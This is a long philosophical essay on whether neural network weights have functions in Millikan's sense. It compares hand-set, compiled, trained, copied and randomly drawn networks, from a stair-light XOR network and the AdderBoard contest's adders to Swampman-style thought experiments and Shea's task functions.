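Another program sorts a list of numbers by counting, for each number, how many others are smaller. In the list 30, 10, 20, two numbers are smaller than 30, so 30 goes third. Equal numbers would get the same place, so a second version first adds a tiny amount to each number depending on its position in the original list.

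Lindner and colleagues built the compiler Tracr mainly to help test interpretability methods, which try to work out how a network does what it does. These methods are hard to check on trained networks because nobody knows the right answer, but for a compiled network the answer is in the program. Researchers therefore compile a sorter to have a network with a known mechanism, not because they need numbers sorted, and it serves that purpose by sorting in a known way.

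They also made networks that are partly compiled and partly trained. They kept every compiled weight fixed and trained a single table that translates between the long lists of numbers and shorter ones, so that the smaller network would carry out the same computation as the original. The smaller network dropped information it did not need and stored less important variables in overlapping places. Its compiled and trained weights have different origins, but they all serve the same computation.

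### Adding with ten numbers

The AdderBoard, a contest run by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, asks for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random test sums right. The contest began when Papailiopoulos gave two AI coding tools the same instruction to train the smallest network they could. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 weights, and Codex one with 1,644. Other people have since made much smaller ones, and the contest ranks hand-set and trained networks separately. The lists in April 2026 compared as follows:

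| | Set by hand | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 21 | 19 |
| Fewest weights | 10 | 62 |
| Most weights | 197 | 6,080 |
| Lowest accuracy | about 100% | 99.03% |

To add, a network has to line up the matching digits, add each pair, and carry a 1 where needed. Several hand-set entries detect the carry with two relu units, much as the stair light detects two raised switches. Let s be the sum of two digits and any carry from the previous column. The new carry can then be

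carry = relu(s − 9) − relu(s − 10)

This gives 0 when s is 9 or less and 1 when it is 10 or more. For 47 + 85, the right-hand column has s = 12, so the carry is 3 − 2 = 1 and the digit is 12 − 10 = 2. The next column has s = 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so the carry is 4 − 3 = 1 and the digit is 3. The answer is 132.

Papailiopoulos explains that hand-set networks can be much smaller because gradient descent does not have to find them. A ten-weight layout may have a setting that adds perfectly but that training never reaches. Trained networks are still shrinking. *57 Parameters Is All You Need* (Zarechnev, 2026), which credits Claude as co-author, reports one smaller than any on the April list. The counts depend partly on the contest's rules, which count a number once even if the network uses it in several places. *TinyAdder* is a hand-set network with nine weights, and its author admits to "pushing the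 rules".

The contest also requires the program running the network to be generic, so that the same code would work with other weights on another task. This keeps entrants from putting the addition into the code instead of the network. An entry's ability to add must therefore come from its weights and layout.

### What a maker's intention passes on

The stair-light network, like Swampman, isn't a copy of anything, but an engineer made it on purpose. On Millikan's theory, the engineer's intention has the function of bringing about what the engineer intends, in this case by producing a network that controls the lamp. The network therefore has the derived function of controlling the lamp by the XOR rule. It has this function before anyone runs it, and would have it even if the engineer had got the arithmetic wrong.

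The parts of a hand-written network get their functions in the same way. The second unit's function is to detect that both switches are up, because the engineer chose it for that purpose. A trained circuit, by contrast, gets a derived function only if learning algorithms can pass functions on.

When a compiler produces the weights, nobody chooses them individually, and the person who wrote the program about the letter "x" may never look at them. But people use compilers to get networks that do what their programs describe, so a compiler has a relational function, as a chameleon's skin does. Given this program, Tracr has the adapted function of producing weights that calculate the fraction of "x"s, and the weights derive their function from that. Tracr's own function may come at first from its makers' intentions, and later also from people copying it for its results. Some of the weights also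 have ancestors, because Tracr builds each block from one in its library, and a different library block would have produced different weights.

The layers that do nothing are a harder case. No programmer wanted them, and the calculation doesn't need them. But if one of them changed the numbers passing through it, the answers would be wrong, and someone would have to fix Tracr. So it seems best to say that such a layer has the function of filling a place that the layout requires without changing the numbers. Tracr may also allow for values that a variable never takes, because it lists the possible values by simple rules. If it writes a lookup table entry for such a value, the entry has the function of giving the right result, even though it will never be used.

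The builders of seven of the 21 hand-set adders list AI coding tools among what they used, so a person may have chosen few of the weights. The argument about the compiler applies to these adders too. A user who asks for a small adder intends to get one, and people keep using coding tools because the tools often deliver what users ask for. The weights can derive their function from the user's intention or from the success that keeps the tools in use, whether or not the tool has intentions of its own.

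A lucky typing error shows that a part's good effects need not be its function. Suppose the engineer means to type −1 inside the stair light's second unit but types −0.9, and the real switches happen to send 0.9 rather than 1 when they are up. With the intended number, two raised switches would give 1.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the lamp would glow faintly when it should be off. With the typo, they give 1.8 − 2 × 0.9 = 0, so the lamp is off.

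The number still has the function the engineer intended, which is to make the second unit respond only when both switches are up, and it does that better than the intended number would have. But nobody chose −0.9 because it suits weak signals, so allowing for weak signals is not one of its functions. It is like a helpful mutation in the first animal that has it. Allowing for weak signals could become a function if the engineer noticed the error, saw that it helped and left it in. It could also become one if users compared networks with −1 and −0.9 and kept copying the second kind. The number would then meet Millikan's conditions for a direct proper function, even if no one knew why it worked better.

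Archaeologists deal with similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artifacts notes that some disciplines use the word for anything people make or use, even things they made unintentionally. A sharp shell that someone used to scrape hides matters as much to the study of a culture as a flint scraper made for the purpose.

Someone could also print out the weights of a trained network and type them into a new file. The file would be an ordinary copy, even though a person typed it, because every number in it depends on a number in the original. It would inherit what any other copy would, even if the typist didn't know what the numbers were for. Typing a ten-weight adder would take a minute, but typing the 1.61 billion weights of OPEN-1B at one per second, day and night, would take about 51 years.

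Other weight files are partly copied and partly new. One of the trained adders, with 275 weights, came from an adder with 311 weights through a mathematical technique that keeps the most important part of a table of numbers. An engineer could also study how a trained network carries the 1 and write new weights that use the same method. The method would then come from the trained network, but the numbers would not.

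### Functions nobody intends

According to the simplest theory of artifacts, a thing's function is whatever someone intends it to do when designing, making or using it. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, objects that artifacts also have functions nobody intends, which sociologists call latent functions. For example, a totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity even if no one in the tribe has that aim.

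Artiga thinks that theories based only on selection have the opposite problem. The first zipper was for fastening clothes before anyone had copied it. An amulet against the evil eye has the function of warding it off, although no amulet has ever done so. Similarly, a network that someone writes to predict lottery numbers would have that function even if it never predicted them correctly.

This objection is weaker against Millikan, because the zipper, the amulet and the lottery network can all derive functions from their makers' intentions. Her theory also allows an amulet to have a second function. If people kept making amulets because wearing them was comforting, then comforting the wearer is a direct proper function of later amulets, whatever their makers believe.

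Artiga's own theory combines the two sources. An effect is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if people have reproduced that type of artifact partly because it had the effect, and if someone in control of the artifact designs it, makes it or intends to use it for that effect. The first stair-light network meets only the second condition, so its function is not a paradigm case. A copy that an electrician installs because earlier copies worked meets both. The distilled chat model learned to count letters without anyone noticing or intending it, so counting letters would not be a paradigm case of its function either.

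Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, argue that an account of what artifacts are can't be based on functions, and describe artifacts as objects that belong to "use plans". The idea suits weight files, because the numbers control the stair light only if someone loads them into the right layout, connects the switches and treats the output as an instruction to the lamp.

A thing's function can change when the plans for it change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and added colours and moulds for that purpose. The paper argues that the change in use and the redesign together made it a toy. Similarly, typing −1 in place of −2 makes the stair light stay on when both switches are up, and a family might prefer it that way. If the engineer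 then improved later versions for that use, the rule those versions are supposed to follow would become "at least one switch is up".

### Roman concrete

The engineer knows what each part of the stair-light network does, but nobody knew about the spam filter's circuit for mismatched links while it was forming. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, reports Hurshman's 2024 argument that the parts of opaque neural networks have no functions that come from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. If so, each part of the hand-written network has a function that comes from its maker's intentions, while the trained filter has such a function only as a whole.

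*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* agrees that a network as a whole has a deployment function, which comes from people's purposes. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training only taught it to predict the next token. But the paper rejects Hurshman's conclusion about parts. By its definition, a part has the function of doing something if doing it contributes to the deployment function of the whole system, whether or not anyone has beliefs about the part.

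The paper's example is the concrete the Romans used in the sea, which is unusually durable there because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans did not know about these plates, but the paper holds that the minerals had the function of forming them, because this contributed to the durability the Romans wanted. Similarly, a circuit in a filter that people use against spam can have the function of marking mismatched links, even if no engineer ever finds the circuit. The paper adds that such functions do not depend on the network's training history. If so, a hand-written filter and a trained one with identical weights, deployed for the same purpose, would have the same functions in every part.

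On this view, copying a file would pass on abilities, but each copy would get its functions from the people who design, deploy or use it. If someone ran a copy of the spam filter to study how fraudsters write, the circuit for mismatched links might have a different function in that copy, or none. The original engineers' purpose could still apply to every copy, but only because functions depend on people's purposes, not on the history of the weights.

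The paper gives three reasons for preferring deployment functions. They make it possible for a part to malfunction, they make it possible for a part to misrepresent something, and they fit what interpretability researchers want to know. According to the paper, historical functions share only the first two advantages. These researchers try to predict failures and make models more useful, so they want to know what a part contributes to the tasks people now use the model for.

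A defender of historical functions can accept the concrete example without accepting the theory. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because its structures lasted in seawater, and they lasted because of the plates, then forming plates meets Millikan's conditions in later batches, since those conditions don't depend on anyone's beliefs. The example is evidence against Hurshman's requirement, but it doesn't settle whether functions depend on deployment or on history.

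It is also doubtful that deployment functions allow parts to malfunction. The paper defines a part's function by its contribution to what the whole system is for. If a copying error changes the stair light's −2 to −1, that weight no longer contributes to following the XOR rule, so by this definition it seems to have no function. The paper calls a part faulty when it fails to make its "characteristic" contribution. In the stair light, the engineer's plan settles which contribution is characteristic. In a trained network nobody planned the parts, so the obvious standard is a historical one, namely what the part did in earlier copies or earlier in training. Cummins faces much the same problem with a heart that can't pump.

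The third reason is the strongest, but a network's training history can also help to predict its failures. The letter-counting network that learned to count *b*s by counting *a*s and adding one worked perfectly on strings like those in its training, so someone who looked only at its contribution to the current task would have seen nothing wrong. Someone who knew what its training had rewarded would have expected it to fail on other strings. Still, researchers need only test a circuit on a bank's mail to find out whether it helps the bank to sort that mail today, and deployment functions are the more useful notion for that purpose.

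*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) takes a similar approach to choosing between theories. It proposes that the right notion of purpose for an AI system is the one that would give its human interpreters the most knowledge. Candidates include the designers' purposes and whatever promotes the system's own survival, as with a wasp. The book calls the answer "far from obvious". The AdderBoard shows how much these could differ. The designers want a network that adds, but every entry does that, so the ones that attract attention and get copied do so because they are small.

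Millikan doesn't have to choose, because she counts proper function as only one of several useful notions. She could accept that whole systems have deployment functions, which largely match the functions they derive from their makers' intentions. The real disagreement is about parts that nobody designed and copies that people use for something new.

### People made from written DNA

Sebastián (2016), in *Functions and mental representation*, considers humans whose DNA comes from a laboratory. In his first example, scientists map Davidson's DNA, build a duplicate, and place it in a cell that grows into a person called Dollyman. Sebastián grants that historical theories can give Dollyman's traits functions, because he is a copy of Davidson. Dollyman corresponds to a file of trained weights that someone has retyped by hand, since in both cases the information passes through a written list and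 still depends on the original.

In the second example, a computer reads the output of a random number generator in pairs of digits, with 00 standing for the DNA base A, 01 for T, 10 for G and 11 for C, so that 01101100 becomes TGCA. A machine builds the DNA, and scientists put it into a suitable cell. Nearly all such DNA would produce nothing alive, but by an enormous coincidence some might produce a person. Sebastián calls the first such person Randoman. Unlike Swampman, he could clearly exist under the actual laws of nature, and he is born and grows up like anyone else.

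One could object that Randoman has some evolutionary history because the cell comes from evolution. Sebastián replies that evolution did not select such cells for representing the world, so they can't pass that function on to Randoman's brain. He compares the case to a painting machine that follows a list of strokes. If the list records the strokes in Picasso's *Guernica*, the machine produces a copy, but if the list is random and the result happens to look like *Guernica*, the horse's head in it is not a copy of Picasso's.

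Hand-written weights fall between these two examples, because nobody copied them and they didn't come about by chance. The biological counterpart would be a person whose DNA a designer composed without copying any human. On Millikan's definitions, this person's eyes would seem to get their function from the designer's intentions, which is harder to accept than the same conclusion about a stair light. If the designer had wanted the eyes only as ornaments, their function would be decoration, however well the person saw with them.

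Sebastián uses Randoman against theories on which some mental states need a history of natural selection to be about anything. Randoman goes into a shop because he thinks he sees strawberries, finds that they are raspberries, and buys peaches instead. He explains this, as anyone would, by his desires and a mistaken perception. If science could fully explain his behaviour without saying that his states are about strawberries, it could explain everyone else's that way too. Otherwise, his states are about strawberries even though evolution never selected them. Sebastián concludes that evolutionary history isn't needed in either case. He adds that if Randoman had no conscious experience, experimenting on him would raise few ethical problems, which he expects few people to accept.

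Defenders of historical theories can reply that Randoman's states only resemble real representations, as a liquid with a different chemical structure could resemble water. Sebastián answers that ordinary people also have whatever states Randoman has. If those states explain Randoman's behaviour, they also explain everyone else's, and the additional historical property isn't needed to explain it.

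Similarly, the weights and layout of a hand-set adder are enough to explain how it gets 132 from 47 and 85, so the same must be true of a trained adder. This explanation leaves out why the weights are there and what would count as repairing them. Historical theories of function are meant to answer those questions, and their answers differ for the two adders.

The argument also applies only to theories that require natural selection, as Sebastián acknowledges. Randoman learns to talk and to tell strawberries from raspberries, and learning may also produce functions. On Garson's theory, connections in Randoman's brain can acquire functions during his childhood if they outlast others because of what they do. On Roloff's account they cannot, because the mechanism that strengthens them did not evolve and has no function to pass on.

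## Randomly assembled weights and the machine Swampman

Sebastián's Randoman grows from DNA whose sequence a random number generator happened to produce. A generator can fill a weight file in the same way, and if the network is very small, it could plausibly work.

### The odds

The stair-light network contains nine numbers, three for each hidden unit and three for the output. Suppose a computer draws each of them at random from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. There are 5⁹, or 1,953,125, possible draws, and exactly one of them is the network that the engineer worked out on paper. But other draws follow the XOR rule too. One has the engineer's two units in the opposite order, and another is

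output = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

which gives 1 when the switches are in different positions and 0 when they are in the same position. In all, 198 of the possible draws control the lamp correctly, or about one in 9,900. A computer would find one in a fraction of a second.

Random generation has practically no chance of producing a specific large network. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each fills a file of 112 billion bits. If the generator sets each bit by a coin toss, the chance of getting that exact file is 1 in 2 to the power of 112 billion, and that denominator has almost 34 billion digits.

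A randomly drawn network need not match a trained network's weights exactly to behave like it, since most weights can change a little without any visible effect. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance of drawing a network that behaves like a trained one. It measures the difference in behaviour by the KL divergence, which is the amount by which a student's loss in distillation exceeds its lowest possible value. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated chance of drawing a network within a KL divergence of 0.01 is about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. This is about as likely as picking one particular atom at random from the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

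Scherlis and Belrose get this figure by starting from the trained weights, moving in a random direction, and measuring how far they can go before the predictions change too much. They repeat this in many directions to estimate the size of the region in which networks behave alike. That size depends on the distance raised to the power of the number of weights, so a direction in which they can go twice as far counts 2^(31 million) times as much. A small sample of directions nearly always misses the ones that count most, so the region looks too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by favouring directions in which the predictions change slowly, but the true odds may still be higher than their estimate.

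Their figure is also not comparable with the odds for coin tosses, because Scherlis and Belrose assume that the weights come from the distribution engineers use to start a training run. Draws from this distribution mostly lie close to zero, and training can move weights to values that such draws rarely reach. Coin tosses would produce the exact 16-bit file of a network with 31 million weights once in about 10 to the power of 149 million tries. Comparing the two figures would make an exact copy seem likelier than a network that merely behaves the same.

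### Random draws that pass a test

Someone can find a working network by drawing random weights until a set passes a test. Chiang and colleagues studied this method in 2023 under the name Guess and Check. As *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) describes it, a program draws all the weights, runs the network on the training examples, and discards it unless it gets every one right. With 20 yes-or-no examples, a person tossing a coin would get them all right on average once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) attempts. A random network can do even worse when there are few examples, because it may lean towards the same answer for every input.

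According to Scherlis and Belrose, the networks that Chiang and colleagues kept did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the architecture of ordinary networks, which compute simple functions when their weights are random. A simple function that fits the examples will usually fit similar cases too. The result held when the researchers changed how they measured error, but not when they used an architecture without this bias toward simple functions.

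Other experiments found that randomly drawn networks did poorly on new cases. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the conflicting experiments had used different amounts of training data. They found that in binary networks, which are a simplified kind of network, the advantage of gradient training over random drawing generally shrinks as the training set grows.

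Suppose a company draws files of random weights until one correctly identifies the spam in a set of test messages, deletes the failures, and installs copies of the successful file in its offices. The original file has no ancestors, so it has no direct proper function, but its copies do. Their ancestor identified spam, the deleted files did not, and this difference explains why the copies exist. It doesn't matter that the weights were random, since mutations are random too. The original file may still have a derived function from the start, either because the company wanted a spam filter or because people have kept using Guess and Check for the networks it finds.

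On Garson's theory, a thing can get a function by outlasting others, but only in a population whose members affect one another's chances. Here each file passes or fails regardless of the others, so on this theory passing the test doesn't give it a function. If the company had instead drawn a thousand files and kept the best, each would have affected the others' chances, and sorting spam could be a function of the winner. It is hard to believe that a file's having a function depends on whether the company keeps the first good file or the best one. This counts against the population requirement rather than against the idea that testing can give a file a function.

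Researchers also make random changes to weights that are already good. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, start with a pre-trained language model and change its list of weights θ to

θ′ = θ + σε

where ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve and σ is small, for instance 0.005. If the random number for a weight of 0.31 is 1.4, the weight becomes 0.317. Gan and Isola make many changed copies, 5,000 in one experiment, score each on a small set of problems, keep the best 50 or so, and let these vote on the answer to each new problem. With the same amount of computation for training, this mostly did as well as standard methods of further training or better, although the vote makes the result more expensive to run.

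The method works only near a good starting point. Helpful changes to the weights are very rare around an untrained network but common around large pre-trained models, and their share grows with the size of the model. Gan and Isola reproduced the pattern in a small network that continues curves. When pre-trained on several types of curve, the network had many helpful changes nearby, whereas an untrained network had almost none. A network pre-trained only on straight lines already drew them so well that no change could help. Most of the helpful changes to language models improve one task and make others worse.

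These models are unlike Swampman because each new file reproduces the original almost exactly and inherits whatever functions the original's circuits had. Only the change is random. Like the engineer's lucky typing error, a helpful change has no function of its own at first. It could gain one in later copies if it caused the better score and people made those copies because of that score.

That proviso is in doubt. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar search that tried 300 changes and tested the 20 with the highest scores on fresh problems. On a collection of school mathematics problems, the search found changes that still helped in 12 of 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the 20 did. The rest had scored well by luck, so they were selected without being selected *for* anything. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026)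 leaves the weights unchanged and instead creates each version of the model by adding a different fixed set of random numbers to the scores of possible tokens. A vote among the best versions matched the gains from changing the weights, and sometimes exceeded them. This suggests that much of the gain comes from choosing among varied answers, though it does not rule out useful structure near pre-trained weights. Gan and Isola attribute part of their gain to better formatting, so some of the changes they kept may be for writing answers in the expected form, if they are for anything.

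### A working part of a random network

A single random draw can also contain a working network. Suppose a network for the two switches has 5,000 hidden units, each with three incoming numbers and one outgoing number, all drawn at random from the whole numbers −2 to 2. A given combination of four numbers turns up on average once in 625 units, so the network will contain about eight copies of each of the engineer's two units. If someone keeps one copy of each and sets all the other numbers to 0, the stair-light network remains, although nobody chose any of its numbers.

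Ramanujan, Wortsman and Kembhavi (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave a large image network random weights and never changed them. They used an algorithm called edge-popup to choose which connections to keep. The remaining network was smaller than ResNet-34, a standard image network, but classified photographs as well as a trained ResNet-34.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, did the same for translation. They drew a single table of random weights and made all the layers of a network by deleting different entries from it. On two standard tests, the resulting networks scored 29.45 and 17.29 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. With a fixed word table from a pre-trained model, the networks scored 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92% of what a trained network achieved.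 This version is only partly random, because the word table was copied from a model with a training history.

The working part exists before anyone finds it, but so do countless others. Each connection can be kept or removed, so a network with 20,000 connections contains 2 to the power of 20,000 parts, which do many different things. Similarly, a large enough grid of random letters contains the word "heart", along with most other short words. The list of connections to keep therefore determines whether the result is a translator or noise. That list depends on the training examples in the same way as trained weights do, even though the weights here are random.

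On Millikan's theory, the part can have a derived function if people have kept using such search algorithms because the parts they find work. It gets a direct function only when someone copies it for what it does. Garson's theory seems to give the surviving connections functions immediately. They survive because of what they contribute, and they affect one another's chances of survival because whether one is worth keeping depends on which others remain. They also have real rivals, which ordinary training does not provide. But the objections to counting retention as selection apply here too, since a connection that survives the search has been kept but not reproduced.

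### What a machine Swampman would have to be

Among these networks, only a file drawn at random and never tested is a good counterpart to Swampman. It reproduces no earlier file, and nobody has kept it because of what it does, so neither Millikan's theory nor Garson's gives it the function of sorting spam or controlling a lamp. If a program wrote 10,000 random stair-light files to a disk without running any of them, on average about one would control the lamp correctly, but nobody would know which.

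Some randomly drawn weights have a purpose even before anyone tests them. Engineers begin most training runs by drawing random weights, and they have kept certain methods of drawing them because training from those weights goes well. Weights drawn to start training have the derived function of being a good starting point. If they could already sort spam, that would be an accident, just as a log in a woodpile might happen to make a good bench.

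The numbers also need a program to read them. The nine numbers of a working stair light may do nothing useful if they are read in a different order or layout, and the bits of a large file could equally well be a sound recording. People wrote the program and chose the layout, so the file is more like Randoman's DNA, which needs an evolved cell, than like Swampman, who comes complete. An exact counterpart to Swampman would be a whole computer that came together by chance with its program and weights in place. The difference matters little for the question about spam, since a generic program gives a file no particular job.

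A machine Swampman would probably stop being one soon after people noticed it. Anyone who knowingly uses the file has a purpose for it. An owner who keeps it because of its test results, or copies it, begins to give it or its copies a history, although testing doesn't change the file's past.

### Whether the historical theory survives Swampman

Critics of teleosemantic theories use Swampman as a counterexample because he seems to think. Millikan replies that thinkers are a real kind and that Swampman only resembles its members, and Karen Neander agrees. *What really lives in the swamp?* (Richmond, 2025) adds that he resembles them because philosophers wanted a creature that did. Critics may answer that the best explanation of his behaviour would still credit him with thoughts. Defenders can reply that scientists often describe things in terms of kinds they don't belong to, as engineers do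 when they model traffic as a fluid.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, offers a different defence. Many teleosemanticists accept that Swampman has no thoughts and treat this as a correction of common sense, like the discovery that whales aren't fish. Papineau thinks they don't need to go that far. He compares their theory with the discovery that water is H₂O. People can imagine a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has another composition, but this doesn't count against the discovery, which concerns what water actually is. Teleosemantics likewise describes what representations in the actual world have in common, which is a history of selection. Papineau accepts that teleosemantics would be false if a swampman actually existed and represented things.

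Small networks put some pressure on this defence, because random stair lights are real. They don't refute it, since a stair light has no goals and hardly represents anything, but the defence now depends on the odds. Papineau says that complex representational systems could not in reality arise by chance, and the estimate for Pythia 31M supports him for anything resembling a language model. The same odds mean that anyone who finds a file that writes good English can be sure it came from training, and that real doubt remains only for files as small as the stair light. This answers the complaint that historical theories make functions unknowable because nobody can see a thing's past.

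The critics can still say that a shared past is incidental, since what matters about representations is how they guide behaviour now. Papineau replies with an analogy to watches. We could count anything portable that shows the time as a watch, whether or not anyone designed it, but he sees no point in doing so, because every actual watch has a maker, and understanding one means asking what the maker meant each part to do. This shows that it is convenient to include history in the definition, but not that a watch without that history would no longer be a watch.

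Richmond accepts that Swampman can't serve as a counterexample, but he thinks the case works as an experiment on scientific explanation. Neuroscientists test whether a brain area matters for a task by studying animals without it. If the animals perform the task equally well and in the same way, the area wasn't needed. Researchers who study how frogs catch prey use cardboard cutouts in place of insects, and this is an accepted method. Richmond similarly removes a thinker's past. He imagines sending Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both teams would build equally good models of their subject's memory and navigation, and both would talk about representations. He concludes that such explanations don't depend on a history of selection, so scientists have no reason to define representation by one.

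An obvious worry about experiments of this kind is that something else may compensate for the missing part, as brains sometimes do after an injury. Richmond finds nothing that could compensate here, because the two teams don't even know whose subject has a past. Some teleosemanticists answer that Swampman has a short history of learning and survival by the time he reaches the laboratory. Richmond replies that he could be sent there sooner, and that if such a short history is enough, these philosophers have to explain why their theory includes evolution at all.

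One can carry out Richmond's experiment with weight files. One team gets the engineer's stair light and another gets a random draw with the same nine numbers. The files are identical, so the teams' accounts of how the network works can't differ. But if a copying error then changes −2 to −1 in both files, only the first team can learn from the engineer that this is a fault. Richmond's argument is about explaining capacities, and he allows that history matters for other questions. His argument is therefore a serious objection to historical theories of representation, but only a weak one to a historical theory of what things are for.

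### Having a past and looking as if one did

Demski's blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "optimized". In the first, something has gone through a process that improved it, such as training or natural selection. In the second, it has the structure one would expect from such a process, whether or not it went through one, so assuming a purpose predicts its features well. Swampman is optimized only in the second sense, and so is a randomly assembled weight file that sorts spam.

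Demski regards it as largely open whether something must actually have been optimized to have meaning or need only look optimized, since both views have unwelcome consequences. Gas particles in space form so many patterns that some will briefly spell "1+1=2" somewhere. If looking optimized is enough, this accidental pattern means something. If a real history of optimization is necessary, the pattern means nothing, but neither do Swampman's first thoughts. Demski suggests that Swampman's thoughts need not stay meaningless, because his brain would soon start to correct them as he looked around, whereas the pattern in the gas falls apart immediately.

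One reader objects in a comment that the two accidents differ even at the first moment, because Swampman has a mechanism that produces thoughts and others that act on them, while the gas has neither. This suggests a way to distinguish a weight file on a disk from a running network. The file is like the pattern in the gas until a program runs it, and then some parts produce signals that others use.

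Another comment on the post points out that a randomly assembled English speaker would almost certainly talk nonsense, and that a random textbook would be mostly false. Swampman makes sense only because the story's inventor picked him out of all the possible accidents, so some selection happens outside the story. The same is true of the random spam filter in this comparison. Unlike a random textbook, which will probably continue with false sentences after twenty lucky true ones, a random network that gets twenty examples right may well get the next ones right, because ordinary layouts favour simple functions. Part of the network's success therefore comes from its layout, and people have kept using such layouts because they work.

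### Theories that do without history

Some philosophers avoid the Swampman problem by basing functions on what a thing would do now. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, examines two such theories. Timothy Schroeder holds that a part gets its function from a system that regulates it, as the body regulates its temperature. A brain state then represents prey if some mechanism would correct it whenever it didn't match the presence of prey. For Bence Nanay, a part's function is whatever would contribute to the survival and reproduction of the organism and its relatives. Swampman's brain regulates itself and would help him survive, so on both theories he can represent things.

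Hundertmark's objection concerns the word "would". If it refers to the animal's actual circumstances, functions disappear too easily. In a dark room no mechanism can correct a visual state, so on Schroeder's theory a person who hallucinates a tiger there sees nothing in particular. On Nanay's theory, an animal that can't reproduce because it has no mate left would lose its functions. To avoid this, Schroeder and Nanay can say that "would" refers to standard conditions, just as a sugar cube wrapped in plastic film is still soluble because it would dissolve without the film. But the standard conditions for an eye include light, a healthy optic nerve and a brain that works as it should. Hundertmark argues that these are the conditions the eye was designed for, and that design in nature comes from selection, so the theories depend on the past again.

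Defenders could try to define standard conditions without history, or base a part's function on what parts of its type do. Hundertmark considers the second reply more promising, though he doubts that it avoids the problems that made people abandon history. For one thing, defenders would have to explain what makes something a part of that type.

The dilemma is especially difficult for a random weight file. In its actual circumstances, stored on a disk, the file sorts nothing. Under the right conditions, with the right program and layout, it would sort spam, but with another program it would do something else. For a trained file, the right program is the one used in training. A random file was never trained, so the only reason to call one program the right one is that the file sorts spam when run with it. A theory of function that ignores history would therefore need to start with the whole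 running system rather than the file.

### What feedback can add

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) uses the term "task functions" for the functions that matter for representation. They depend on both present abilities and history, though the history can be very short. An outcome is a task function if the system reaches it reliably from different starting points and despite disturbances, and if something has stabilized the system's tendency to reach it. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival can stabilize this tendency.

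Shea's example is a small robot that moves along a line. It subtracts its position from an internal target and drives in the direction of the difference. With a target of 7, it moves right from 3 and left from 9, and it stops at 7. Suppose an earthquake in a workshop throws such a robot together by chance, and an aftershock changes the target to 5, so it now stops at 5. It may be failing to reach 7, or it may be succeeding at a new task, and Shea thinks nothing determines which. But if the robot recharged several times at a power source at 7 before the aftershock, it was still running, and still tended to go to 7, partly because it had gone there, so stopping at 5 afterwards is a failure.

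Shea tells a similar story about two monkeys that lightning creates in a swamp. One reaches for a grape and gets it, while the other always reaches 15 degrees too far to the right. At first, he says, there is no substantial sense in which one is right and the other wrong. The second monkey is hungry and gets nothing to eat, but that doesn't make its reach wrong, because hunger is itself one of the states whose purpose is in question. Once the monkeys have lived for a while, the first one's way of reaching has fed it and shaped its learning, so its reaches can now be right or wrong.

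Shea therefore accepts that a swamp creature has no representations when it is created. He finds this much easier to accept than the usual view, on which it would have none even after a long life. Richmond's proposal to send Swampman to the laboratory sooner targets this first moment. Shea can answer that there are not yet any successes or failures for representations to explain. Richmond replies that cognitive scientists can still explain patterns in behaviour, whether or not they count as successes. They disagree, then, about what representations are supposed to explain.

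The robot gained a function without learning anything or changing how it worked, and a network with fixed weights might do the same. A random spam filter can't learn from its classifications, since nothing changes its weights and it handles every message separately. But suppose its owner reads the results, finds them useful and keeps paying for the server. Then the filter is still running partly because it caught spam, much as the robot is still running because it reached the power source. Shea introduces this route for the persistence of organisms, but his robot suggests that it applies to machines too. If nobody reads the results and the server would have stayed on anyway, catching spam doesn't help explain why the filter is still running, so the filter gains no function.

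Not every durable thing gains a task function by this route. A hard rock outlasts soft ones, but its hardness doesn't bring about the same outcome by different means as conditions change, so the rock has no task function. The stair light is a doubtful case, because it responds to only four situations and produces the correct output in each by a fixed calculation.

A language model with fixed weights can also adjust to corrections during a conversation, because the earlier text is part of its input. If lightning or a random number generator produced such a model, a user who approved some answers and rejected others could stabilize one way of answering. On Shea's theory, this would seem to give the model a task function that lasts until the conversation ends, although its weights would not change. A new conversation would start without that function, unless people had meanwhile kept the model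 running because it gave such answers.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Shea's reply to ordinary language models. These models have not evolved, so theories that rely only on biological evolution have difficulty with them, but learning, design and stable success could still make their inner states represent things. Trained models resemble Swampman in lacking an evolutionary past, but they have a history of training, while he has no history at all. Swampman in his first moment is therefore comparable to a file of random weights, not to a trained model.

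### If experience needs functions

If Dretske is right that conscious experience depends on functions acquired in the past, Swampman feels nothing at first, even if he stubs his toe and cries out. He could begin to feel something later only if functions acquired through learning are enough for experience, without any from evolution.

The same condition would apply to networks. Suppose a trained network had experiences because of functions it got from training. An exact copy of its file would inherit those functions, and an identical second training run would produce them again, so both could have the experiences too. A randomly generated network that happened to have the same weights would have no experiences. It would still give the same answers when asked how it felt, so neither its weights nor its answers could reveal the difference.

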